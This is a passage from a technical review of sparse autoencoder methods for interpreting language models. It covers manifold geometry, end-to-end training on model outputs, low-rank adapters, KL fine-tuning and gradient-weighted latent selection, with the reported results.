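Experiments on Llama 3.1 8B have found SAE latents that each represent part of the same manifold. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It can give each point its own latent, use a few latents as coordinates for the whole manifold, or use a moderate number of latents that cover overlapping regions. SAEs trained on synthetic data did all three, depending on how many latents they used for each reconstruction. On real activations, Goodfire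 found latents that cover overlapping regions. For example, one latent responds to cold weather at one end of a temperature manifold, and another responds to extreme heat at the other end. According to Shi and colleagues, the underlying study tested five SAE architectures, and the variance explained kept rising until the number of latents far exceeded the dimensions of the space containing the manifold. Each manifold therefore takes up more of the dictionary than its dimensions require.

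Zaher and colleagues tested whether the geometry of a layer's activations predicts how SAE error scales with width. They measured the reconstruction error of 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer they also estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which nearby activations differ, and their curvature, how quickly the activations depart from a flat surface. Curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between the layers of Gemma 2 9B in how fast error fell with width. Both properties change with depth, which could have explained the relationship, so they also tested predictions on blocks of layers left out of the fit. The geometric measures predicted these layers more accurately than any of the curves based on depth alone.

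Curvature and intrinsic dimension rise together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues used 150 artificial manifolds to separate their effects. For manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as SAE width increased, and curvature for 9%. For the error left at the largest width, curvature accounted for 51% of the variation and intrinsic dimension for 23%. SAEs reconstructed completely flat manifolds almost perfectly. These results are the best evidence that curvature can cause error that extra width is slow to remove.

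A fixed number of active latents can only produce points in a flat subspace, which misses a curved surface by an amount that grows with distance. But as the SAE gets wider, each group of latents can cover a smaller and flatter patch, so this mismatch doesn't prove that curvature creates a permanent floor on the error. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a floor at only six layers of the real models. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher floors, but the SAEs had also trained for different lengths of time depending on their width. All of this work on geometry measures squared error rather than the loss after a splice, so it is unknown how much of the loss gap comes from curved features.

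## Training autoencoders on the model's output

Squared error is a poor guide to the loss gap, so an obvious alternative is to train the SAE on the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). At the same L0, their SAEs left less than half the loss gap of SAEs trained on squared error. But one version seems to have achieved this partly by changing what the later layers compute, which is a serious problem for a tool meant to show how the model works.

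### Capacity spent on unused detail

Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it helps explain the model's behaviour on text like its training data. Larger SAEs keep finding more features. Bricken and colleagues had observed feature splitting, in which a larger, sparser SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones. A dictionary of any realistic size therefore leaves some features out, and the choice of training loss affects which ones. An SAE trained on squared error keeps the features that most improve the reconstruction, so much of its dictionary may go to distinctions that the later layers never use.

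Some latents in GPT-2 small look like examples of this. At layer 6, an SAE trained on squared error had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "issued by". An SAE trained partly on the model's output had latents for "by" that covered a broad range of contexts. The difference was reversed in a cluster of latents that mostly respond to the token separating one text from the next, where 48 came from the SAE trained partly on the output and 2 from the other.

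Layer 10 is a clearer example. The SAE trained on squared error had 593 latents pointing partly away from the first principal component (PC1), and the other SAE had 2. The massive activations at the first token lie almost exactly along PC1. At all other tokens, replacing the PC1 coefficient with one from an unrelated text changed the predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change among the first 30 principal components. The SAE trained on squared error still reconstructed this coefficient accurately. The other SAE reproduced it well at the first token (correlation 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (about 0.26). This agrees with Delisle and Tan's result for PC1 in GPT-2.

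### The three losses

Braun and colleagues compared three training losses, all for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the original model's activation at layer $k$, and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ the activation at the same layer when an SAE is spliced in at layer $l$, so the SAE's output is $\hat{x}^{(l)}$. As before, $P$ and $Q$ are the next-token distributions of the original and spliced models.

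A local SAE has the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \lVert x^{(l)} - \hat{x}^{(l)} \rVert_2^2 + \phi\,\lVert f(x^{(l)}) \rVert_1 .$$

The weight $\phi$ is a sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ divided by the dimension of the activation.

An output-only SAE replaces the squared error with the KL divergence between the two models' predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(P, Q) + \phi\,\lVert f(x^{(l)}) \rVert_1 .$$

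Nothing in this loss requires the reconstruction to resemble the activation.

A downstream SAE adds the squared error at the layers after the splice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{KL}(P, Q) + \phi\,\lVert f(x^{(l)}) \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. Braun and colleagues use "end-to-end" for both the output-only and the downstream SAE.

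The downstream loss deliberately leaves out the error at layer $l$ itself, so that the SAE can drop whatever the later layers don't use. It still penalises that error indirectly. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if $o^{(j)}$ is the output of layer $j$ in the intact model and $\hat{o}^{(j)}$ its output in the spliced model,

$$\hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} = \left(\hat{x}^{(l)} - x^{(l)}\right) + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k} \left(\hat{o}^{(j)} - o^{(j)}\right) .$$

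The original error stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term may therefore encourage some latents that matter less for the output.

### How the gradient reaches the autoencoder

The language model's weights stay frozen in all three methods. Training on the output still needs the later layers, because they determine how a change in the reconstruction changes the predictions. One training step for an output-only SAE goes as follows:

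1. Run the intact model on a text and record $P$ at every position.
2. Run it again with the SAE spliced in at layer $l$, which gives $Q$.
3. Find how the KL divergence changes with each of the spliced model's logits. For $\text{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q)$, this derivative is simply $q - p$, the spliced probabilities minus the original ones.
4. Carry the derivative back through the frozen layers. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the reconstruction, the result is $g = J^\top (q - p)$.
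5. Use $g$ to update the SAE. For an active latent, the gradient for its decoder direction $d_i$ is $f_i\,g$, and the gradient for its coefficient is $d_i^\top g$, plus the sparsity penalty.

For small errors, $q - p \approx \Sigma J (\hat{x} - x)$, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix from the earlier expansion of the KL divergence. The gradients with respect to the reconstruction are then

$$g_{\text{local}} = 2\,(\hat{x} - x), \qquad g_{\text{e2e}} \approx J^\top \Sigma J\,(\hat{x} - x) .$$

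Local training moves the reconstruction straight towards the true activation, whereas training on the model's output scales the movement along each direction by the curvature of the loss in that direction.

In the earlier example, the SAE omits two components of an activation, one of size 3 with a curvature of 0.02 and one of size 1 with a curvature of 2. The local gradient is 6 along the first direction and 2 along the second, so it favours the larger component. The output-based gradient is $0.02 \times 3 = 0.06$ along the first and $2 \times 1 = 2$ along the second, so it is about 33 times larger for the component that matters more for the prediction. Along a direction with no curvature, the output-based gradient is zero and does not correct the SAE's errors.

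Attention lets the reconstruction at one token affect predictions at later tokens, so the reconstruction's gradient sums its effects on all of them. The SAE therefore has to train on whole passages with their tokens in order. A local SAE can train on shuffled activations from many texts, which usually works better.

### Results on GPT-2 small

The main experiment used the residual stream entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero. Each SAE had 46,080 latents, 60 times the dimension of the stream, and trained on 400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens, or about 410 million tokens. Braun and colleagues trained SAEs of each type with a range of sparsity coefficients to compare the types at equal L0 or equal loss gaps.

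At equal L0, both kinds of end-to-end SAE had less than 45% of the local SAE's loss gap. This figure comes from interpolating between the trained SAEs over L0 values from 50 to 300. For closer study, Braun and colleagues chose one SAE of each type with roughly similar loss gaps. In the table, a latent is in use if it was active at least once in 500,000 training tokens.

| SAE at layer 6 | L0 | Latents in use | Loss gap (nats) |
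|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output-only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The local SAE needed two and a half times as many active latents as the output-only SAE for the same loss gap. The downstream SAE used about half as many active latents as the local one and still had a smaller gap.

The advantage was smaller late in the network. The next table compares SAEs with roughly similar L0 at three layers.

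| Layer | Local: gap (L0) | Output-only: gap (L0) | Downstream: gap (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

At layer 10, the end-to-end SAEs' loss gap was 65% to 71% of the local SAE's, though they used somewhat fewer active latents. The 45% figure therefore doesn't apply to every layer.

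Extra training doesn't explain the difference, since neither raising the local SAE's dictionary to 76,800 latents nor doubling its training data noticeably improved it. Braun and colleagues also chose most of their training settings to suit the local SAE and reused them for the other two.

However, the local baseline was a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, and later types of SAE leave much smaller gaps. The L1 penalty shrinks coefficients in all three methods, but a loss based on the output can train the SAE to shrink them in ways that do little harm to the output. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting for shrinkage, a problem that TopK SAEs don't have.

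Braun and colleagues also checked whether the new latents were harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo wrote explanations for about 200 latents from each SAE, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the explanations to predict the latents' activations. At similar L0, the downstream and local SAEs scored about the same. At similar loss gaps, the downstream SAE scored higher at layers 2 and 6, probably because its L0 was lower. There was no clear difference at layer 10.

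### Reaching the right output by a different route

The main danger of training on the output is that different activations can produce the same predictions. Suppose one later layer reads direction $u$, another reads a perpendicular direction $v$, and each raises the logit of "Paris" by the amount it reads. If the true activation has 2 units along $u$ and none along $v$, a reconstruction with 2 units along $v$ and none along $u$ gives the same logit, so the KL divergence is zero. But the spliced model relies on a different layer, and anyone studying the SAE would wrongly conclude that the model represents Paris along $v$ in this text.

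The output-only SAE showed signs of this problem. Its loss gap matched the local SAE's, but its squared error was much larger from layer 6 onward. The spliced model therefore reached similar predictions through quite different internal states.

Part of this difference is due to scale. At layer 6, excluding the first token, the output-only SAE's reconstructions averaged 31% of the length of the true activations, compared with 92% for the local SAE. Shrinking the output lowers the L1 penalty and has little effect on accuracy, because each later layer normalises the length of its input. It can still do some harm, because what the later layers add doesn't shrink with it. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 100 and the next layer adds a vector of length 10. If the SAE shrinks the stream to 31, the layer still adds about 10, so its contribution rises from 10% of the stream's length to 32%.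 When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs reconstructed them much better, but the output-only SAE was still clearly the worst at the later layers.

The output-only SAE also learned different latents when trained from a different random seed. For each latent, Braun and colleagues found the most similar decoder direction in an SAE of the same type trained from another seed. The local SAEs mostly learned similar directions from both seeds, but the output-only SAEs did not, even though their loss gaps and L0 hardly changed. Evidently, many different dictionaries can preserve the output about equally well.

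If the later layers ignore some direction, the gradient $g$ has almost no component along it, so training does little to change the random component along it that each decoder direction starts with. Two SAEs could then differ partly in ways that never affect the predictions. This can't explain all of the difference if their latents also respond to different text.

Local SAEs can also vary a great deal between seeds, so differences between seeds are weaker evidence of a different route than the errors at later layers are. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched latents one to one between SAEs that differed only in random initialisation. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions gave the same match and both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For local SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama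 3 8B, only 30% of latents were shared. TopK SAEs varied more than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, which helps explain why the local SAEs of Braun and colleagues looked so stable.

Two output-only SAEs could also have more in common than a comparison of their individual latents would show. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other latents had little individual effect and often divided up the same low-dimensional subspace in different ways. Similar overlap between output-only SAEs wouldn't explain their large errors at later layers.

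### What the downstream term repairs

Adding the squared error at later layers largely fixed both problems. After layer 6, the downstream SAE's errors were almost the same as the local SAE's, and training from another seed gave similar latents. The downstream SAE was modestly less sparse, with an L0 of 36.8 rather than 27.5, and its loss gap was somewhat smaller.

In the Paris example, the extra term would penalise the swap because the component along $v$ would stay in the stream and the wrong layer would produce the output. Both changes would cause squared error at later layers, even though the final logit was correct.

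The downstream SAE still followed the original model's activations only about as closely as a local SAE with a similar loss gap, and that local SAE is far from perfect. Squared error at later layers also weights every direction equally, so a small but important change in the computation could still incur almost no penalty. At layer 6 itself, the downstream SAE's reconstructions averaged only 56% of the true length, and their directions were less accurate than the local SAE's.

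Its dictionary also differed from the local one. Many of its latents had a close match in the local SAE, but a distinct group pointed in very different directions. These latents could be important features that squared error misses, or a sign that the reconstructions still affect the output by a different route through the model. Comparing the two dictionaries doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

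The weight $\beta$ also needs tuning. Braun and colleagues used 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10, and they didn't search widely for ways to divide the penalty among layers. Other settings might better balance matching the model's output against keeping its route through the later layers.

### Costs and tests on specific tasks

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training on GPT-2 small. At layer 2, a local SAE took under 4 hours to train on one GPU, and the end-to-end SAEs took about 12.5 hours. At layer 10, local training took about 5 hours and end-to-end training about 10. The difference is larger for early layers because local training can stop running the model at the SAE's layer, while end-to-end training must also run forward and backward passes through all the later layers.

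The relative increase in computation from end-to-end training can be much higher for larger models. Karvonen gives the example of training six SAEs at a middle layer. Local training can run half the model once and reuse the activations for all six. End-to-end training needs two complete forward passes and a backward pass for each SAE, which could take up to 48 times as much language-model computation. Later work therefore tried to get most of the benefit from brief fine-tuning or small adapters.

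In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) avoid repeated backward passes by estimating the model's sensitivity once. They average the derivatives of the final layer's activations over 1,000 prompts, keep the part of each activation that lies along the most influential directions, and train an SAE to reconstruct it. The average can miss directions that matter only in certain contexts. Their tests measure how well latents identify concepts, so they don't show how much the method would reduce the loss gap.

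A lower average loss also didn't consistently mean better performance on a specific task, subject-verb agreement, which Braun and colleagues tested with 1,000 examples of each of four sentence patterns. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained after a splice, on a scale from 0% for ablating the whole residual stream to 100% for the intact model.

| SAE at layer 6, similar L0 | Simple sentence | Across a phrase such as "near the cars" | Across a relative clause | Within a relative clause |
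|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 99.6% | 93.2% | 89.1% | 99.1% |
| Output-only | 101.2% | 101.3% | 107.0% | 101.1% |
| Downstream | 95.2% | 79.2% | 95.5% | 98.7% |

A score above 100% means the splice strengthened the preference. The output-only SAE stayed close to 100% at this layer, but the downstream SAE did worse than the local one on three of the four patterns. Other layers gave different rankings, and Braun and colleagues call the tests inconclusive. With so few patterns, the results may mostly reflect noise.

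In another test that kept only the latents with the most effect on each pattern, the output-only SAE preserved the preference with comparatively few latents. The downstream and local SAEs needed more, and their numbers were roughly similar. The output-only SAE was also the most likely to be using a different computational route from the original model.

### Other losses called end-to-end

Braun and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small and a one-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. Later papers tried what they also called end-to-end training on larger models, but they used different losses.

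| Source | KL divergence | Squared error at the SAE's layer | Squared error at later layers | How it enforces sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues, output-only | Yes | No | No | L1 penalty |
| Braun and colleagues, downstream | Yes | No | Yes | L1 penalty |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | No | TopK |
| Karvonen | Yes | Yes | No | TopK in the end-to-end comparison |

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) minimises the KL divergence alone. The baseline was a local TopK SAE, so shrinkage from an L1 penalty can't explain the improvement. On Gemma 2 2B, the spliced model's loss reached 2.60 nats but not 2.59 with the local SAE, and reached 2.57 with the end-to-end SAE. On Llama 3.2 1B, the loss stayed above 2.73 with the local SAE and reached 2.67 with the end-to-end SAE. These gains of a few hundredths of a nat show that the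 output contains useful information that squared error misses, even for a better type of SAE. The end-to-end SAEs may still have been improving after more than a week of training.

Karvonen combines the KL divergence with squared error at the SAE's own layer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\text{KL}\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}} .$$

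He recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch so that the two terms always have the same size. This keeps the reconstruction close to the original activation, whereas the downstream loss constrains only the later layers. When he fine-tuned an SAE on the KL divergence alone, the spliced model's loss on held-out text was almost the same as with the combined loss, but the squared error was much higher. The model's predictions therefore gave little indication of how far the reconstructions had moved.

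In Karvonen's comparison on Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of full end-to-end training also depended on sparsity. With 160 active latents, local training did as well or slightly better. He suggests that squared error is an easier objective and good enough when the SAE can use many latents.

Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs did notably worse than locally trained ones on several SAEBench tests, despite comparable cross-entropy. One of these tests, RAVEL, checks whether changing latents can alter one fact about something, such as a city's location, without altering related facts, such as the language spoken there. The SAEs may have learned different features, or training on neighbouring tokens together may have harmed them. Karvonen also suggests that their latents may be more faithful to the model but more entangled, which would lower their scores. Because his loss includes squared error at the SAE's layer,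 the results don't show how the downstream SAE would score.

### The Goodhart objection

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, so training on the output could make a small loss gap less informative. Braun and colleagues reply that explaining the model's performance is part of the purpose of an interpretability method. Other things being equal, an explanation that accounts for more of the performance is better, so they think it makes sense to optimise measures of this directly.

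The reply is a persuasive reason to include the output in training, but a small loss gap still isn't sufficient evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. The output-only SAE is a good counterexample because it has large errors at later layers. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar problem without end-to-end training. SAEs trained on much less data often came close to the reconstruction quality of a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations, but similar performance didn't guarantee the same features.

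The downstream term makes a misleadingly small loss gap less likely, but it also makes the activations at later layers a training target, so a close match there is weaker evidence than it would be for a local SAE. End-to-end training also loses some of the independence that Bricken and colleagues gained by keeping the later layers out of training. Its latents therefore need other tests, such as whether they recur across seeds and whether changing them has the expected effect on new tasks. There is a wider dispute about whether fidelity to the output should be the main target.

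## Cheaper ways to shrink the loss gap

Training an SAE on the language model's output from start to finish is slow, but two methods get much of the benefit with less compute. One keeps the SAE fixed and slightly retrains the language model around it. The other trains the SAE in the ordinary way and uses the model's output only at the end of training. Each removes roughly a fifth to a half of the loss gap.

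### Where the cost comes from

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because each step needs two forward passes and a backward pass through the language model, and several SAEs can't share stored activations. It also has to use whole passages, in which neighbouring activations resemble each other, rather than shuffled activations from many texts. This similarity may matter less in a short run. When Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs on the language model's output with 32 passages per batch instead of 2, their SAEBench scores barely changed.

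The extra computation grows with the number of training tokens, so using the model's output for only a small part of training avoids most of it.

### Adapting the model to a frozen SAE

Chen and colleagues froze a trained SAE, spliced it into the language model, and trained low-rank adapters (LoRA) on the model's weights. An adapter adds a small correction to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, so that the layer computes

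$$W_0 x + A B x .$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $A$ might have 16 columns and $B$ 16 rows. The adapter then has a rank of 16 and about 131,000 entries, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. Training changes only the adapters, which together form $\Theta$, and its objective is

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \text{KL}(P, Q_\Theta),$$

where $P$ holds the original model's predictions and $Q_\Theta$ those of the adapted model with the SAE spliced in.

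The type of SAE determines where the adapters can go. Adapters before a JumpReLU SAE could reduce the KL divergence by pushing more latents over their thresholds, which would make the code less sparse. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted only the layers after JumpReLU SAEs. They could adapt every layer with TopK SAEs, which have a fixed number of active latents.

In tests on Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs, training the adapters on 15 million tokens reduced the loss gap by 30% to 55%, leaving 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The reduction was largest for narrow SAEs, SAEs with few active latents, and larger language models, possibly because their gaps were larger to begin with. Higher-rank adapters reduced the gap more. The adapters were still improving when training stopped, so longer training might reduce it further.

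To compare against end-to-end training, Chen and colleagues trained their own TopK SAEs with 64 active latents. They saved the local SAE after every 10% of its training and adapted the model to each saved version. The times below include training the SAE.

| Model | Spliced model's loss (nats) | Local SAE with adapters | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.60 | 12 hours | 37 hours |
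| Gemma 2 2B | 2.57 | 12 hours | 243 hours |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.55 | 107 hours | Not reached |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.73 | 9 hours | 96 hours |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.70 | 70 hours | 156 hours |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.67 | Not reached | 213 hours |

On Gemma 2 2B, adapting the model to an SAE, probably the first one saved, gave the same loss as ten days of end-to-end training. On Llama 3.2 1B, the adapters lowered the loss faster at first, but the end-to-end SAE finished with a lower loss. Adapters can't change the directions the SAE has learned, which may have limited them there.

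The adapters also improved benchmark scores with the SAE spliced in. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage. The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.5 points.

| Model and benchmark | Original model | With SAE | With SAE and adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 |
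| Gemma 2 27B, MMLU | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HellaSwag | 55.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, HellaSwag | 61.2 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, HellaSwag | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.7 |

The adapters recovered between a quarter and a half of the points lost to each splice, similar to their effect on the loss. The 0.4-point gain for the 27B model on MMLU could be noise. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, most scores rose for the two smaller models, but three of the four fell for the 27B model.

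### What the adapters correct

After a splice in the residual stream, the later layers' only information about the text comes from the reconstructions. Adapters in those layers therefore can't recover anything the SAE has discarded, but they can help the model make better use of what remains. So at least 30% to 55% of the gap on the Gemma Scope SAEs came from later layers handling the reconstructions badly rather than from missing information.

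The correction seems fairly simple, because adapters on just the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. However, loss rose on 37% of tokens.

With the SAE spliced in, the adapted model's activations at later layers were also slightly closer to the original model's than they were without adapters. So the adapted model didn't reach the right predictions through different computations, as models with output-only SAEs seem to.

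A more basic objection is that the adapted model is no longer the model researchers set out to explain. Chen and colleagues accept that this rules the method out for some purposes. They reply that splicing in an SAE already changes the model, and that the adapters bring its predictions back towards the original's.

The reply is strongest when the adapters come only after the SAE. The latents then respond to each text exactly as they would in the original model, and only their effects on later layers change. Adapters before the SAE also change the activations it receives, so a latent might be active on a text only because training altered the model to suit the SAE. Even when the adapters come only after the SAE, a finding about how a latent affects the output needs checking in the original model.

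### A short fine-tune at the end

Karvonen avoids this objection by changing the SAE instead of the language model. He trains the SAE on squared error for most of the run, then adds the KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. In his main comparison, this was 5% of a 500-million-token run.

The balancing factor makes it possible to change the loss partway through training. In Karvonen's experiments, the squared error was 50 to 1,000 times as large as the KL divergence, depending on the model, the layer and whether the activations were normalised. He multiplies the KL divergence by $\alpha = \text{MSE}/\text{KL}$, as in his end-to-end training, to keep the two terms equal in size.

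If the MSE is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, then $\alpha$ is 500 and the combined loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(200 + 500 \times 0.4) = 200$, the same as the MSE alone. A sparsity penalty tuned for ordinary training therefore keeps about the same relative weight.

Training has to treat $\alpha$ as a constant when it computes gradients, since otherwise the second term would just be another copy of the squared error. The gradient is then

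$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\nabla \text{MSE} + \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}\,\nabla \text{KL}\right) = \frac{\text{MSE}}{2}\,\nabla\left(\ln \text{MSE} + \ln \text{KL}\right),$$

so a 1% reduction in the KL divergence counts for as much as a 1% reduction in the squared error.

Fine-tuning reduced the loss gap by 20% to 50%. Karvonen compared a short fine-tune with full end-to-end training on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,000 latents, of which 20, 40, 80 or 160 were active. With 40 or more active latents, the fine-tuned SAEs did at least as well and took about half the time to train. The reduction in time could exceed 90% if ordinary training ran the model only up to the SAE's layer and reused activations, which Karvonen didn't do. With 20 active latents, the fine-tuned SAE did worse. It hadn't converged, so very sparse SAEs may need more tokens or a different learning rate.

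In a test on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning the SAE also did slightly better than adding adapters to all the language model's layers, and clearly better than adding them only to the layers after the SAE. Fine-tuning can change what the encoder keeps, which adapters after the SAE can't do.

Others have since adopted the method. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a small selection of their SAEs this way, adding a setting for the relative weight of the KL term. They don't report how much the gap shrank. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) applied the method to transcoders, which are sparse networks that reproduce a layer's output from its input. They found that it can improve the model's performance when a transcoder is spliced in.

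### One shared error?

Karvonen suggests that SAEs trained on squared error have a common, easily corrected fault, which all these methods remove. His main evidence is that their gains don't add up. He placed a small linear correction after the SAE,

$$y = \hat{x} + U V \hat{x},$$

where $U$ and $V$ are low-rank matrices, and trained it to reduce the KL divergence. It achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning the whole SAE, and so did a small MLP in the same position. But adding either one to an SAE that he had already fine-tuned brought almost no further improvement.

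He also trained adapters on the SAE's own weights. Rank-2 adapters captured more than half of the benefit of full fine-tuning, even though a rank-2 change to the decoder can move reconstructions only within a plane in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space.

The gains could overlap because the methods all correct a single fault, or because each method corrects the same set of unrelated errors. The rank-2 result is better evidence that much of the correction is simple, although it doesn't show which errors the correction fixes. Poor reconstruction of the first principal component (PC1) is an unlikely explanation for Gemma 2 2B, where Delisle and Tan's PC1 bypass reduced the gap by only 4.7%.

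The success of the linear correction rules out another simple explanation, that squared error just gives the wrong fixed weight to each direction. Suppose the codes $f$ stay the same, and the loss from an error $e$ is $e^\top M e$, with the same invertible matrix $M$ for every token. The best decoder then satisfies

$$M\,\mathbb{E}[e f^\top] = 0, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \mathbb{E}[e f^\top] = 0 .$$

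$M$ drops out, so the decoder that minimises squared error is also the best one under any fixed weighting. A linear correction after the SAE is equivalent to a new decoder, so under a fixed weighting it couldn't help an SAE whose decoder was already optimal. The correction's success suggests that the model's sensitivity to a direction varies from token to token, that errors at different tokens reinforce each other, or that many errors are too large for the quadratic approximation. Incomplete training of the original SAE could also contribute.

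### Effects on other tests

A smaller loss gap didn't reliably make the latents more useful. Karvonen fine-tuned SAEs from SAEBench, whose tests include how well latents identify and separate known concepts. ReLU SAEs improved substantially at identifying concepts with single latents (sparse probing) and at changing one fact without altering related ones (RAVEL), but got worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, improving on the misleading-correlation test and declining on RAVEL. ReLU SAEs may have had more to gain because they start with larger reconstruction errors and suffer from shrinkage.

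Chen and colleagues also found small improvements on several SAEBench tests after adapting Gemma 2 2B to a TopK SAE, and almost no change in how interpretable the latents were. Sparse probing scores for the transcoders that Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned changed by between −0.5 and +1.7 percentage points across four layers, mostly within the noise. One would expect these results if the methods mainly correct how latents combine into a reconstruction and leave the latents' meanings largely unchanged.

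### Choosing latents by their effect on the loss

The gradient-weighted SAEs in *Features that Make a Difference* keep squared error as the training loss but favour latents with a large estimated effect on the model's loss. Instead of ranking latents by their pre-activations $z_i$ alone, as TopK does, they rank them by

$$z_i\left(1 + \beta\,\lvert d_i^\top g \rvert\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, $g$ is the gradient of the language model's loss at that activation, and $\beta$ is 100,000 in the main experiments. The large constant compensates for small gradients, which averaged about 0.00002 to 0.00003 along the latents' directions. Suppose one latent has a pre-activation of 3 and a slope of 0.00001, and another has a pre-activation of 2 and a slope of 0.00004. Their scores are 6 and 10, so the SAE prefers the second latent, but still gives it a coefficient of 2.

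On GPT-2 small, these SAEs had slightly smaller loss gaps than TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents, and similar squared error. The advantage persisted in larger versions of GPT-2. With 32 active latents, 34% of their dictionary was inactive over five consecutive batches, compared with 43% for TopK. Adding a latent's direction to the activations also raised the probabilities of its associated tokens, on average, more than five times as much as it did for TopK.

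The method needs a backward pass through the later layers whenever the SAE runs, even after training, though this added little overhead on GPT-2. It may also work poorly where the loss is flat near an activation but rises further away, because the local slope is then a poor predictor of the effect of a large error.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the token that actually comes next, so the choice of latents can carry information about that token. An ordinary SAE uses only the activation, so part of the small advantage could come from this leak.

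### When matching the original raises the loss

KL fine-tuning brings the spliced model's predictions closer to the original model's, which usually shrinks the loss gap too. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it widened the gap.

One method uses gradients to choose a layer for each token. It estimates how much the activation at each of several layers contributes to the prediction, normalises these scores, and splices in a reconstruction only at the layer with the highest score. A single TopK SAE learns from all the chosen activations. On Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with 64 active latents, the loss gap was −0.20 nats, so the spliced model predicted the text better than the original.

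Zeng and colleagues then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on squared error plus KL divergence, using about 20 million tokens.

| SAE | KL divergence per 512-token passage | Loss gap (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | 495 | −0.20 |
| ScopeSAE after KL fine-tuning | 98 | +0.07 |
| Ordinary TopK SAE at one layer | 109 | +0.10 |

Fine-tuning reduced the KL divergence from about 0.97 to 0.19 nats per token. The fine-tuned SAE was close to an ordinary TopK SAE on both KL divergence and loss gap. Before fine-tuning, the spliced model had a lower loss than the original model, even though its predictions were far from the original's.

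Choosing the layer uses the next token, which could leak the answer here as well. When Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top prediction instead, the gap was still −0.21 nats. Loss fell on tokens where that prediction was correct and rose on the others, which suggests the splice makes the model more confident in its top prediction. This wouldn't lower a well-calibrated model's average loss, but a chat model may be poorly calibrated on the web text used for the test.

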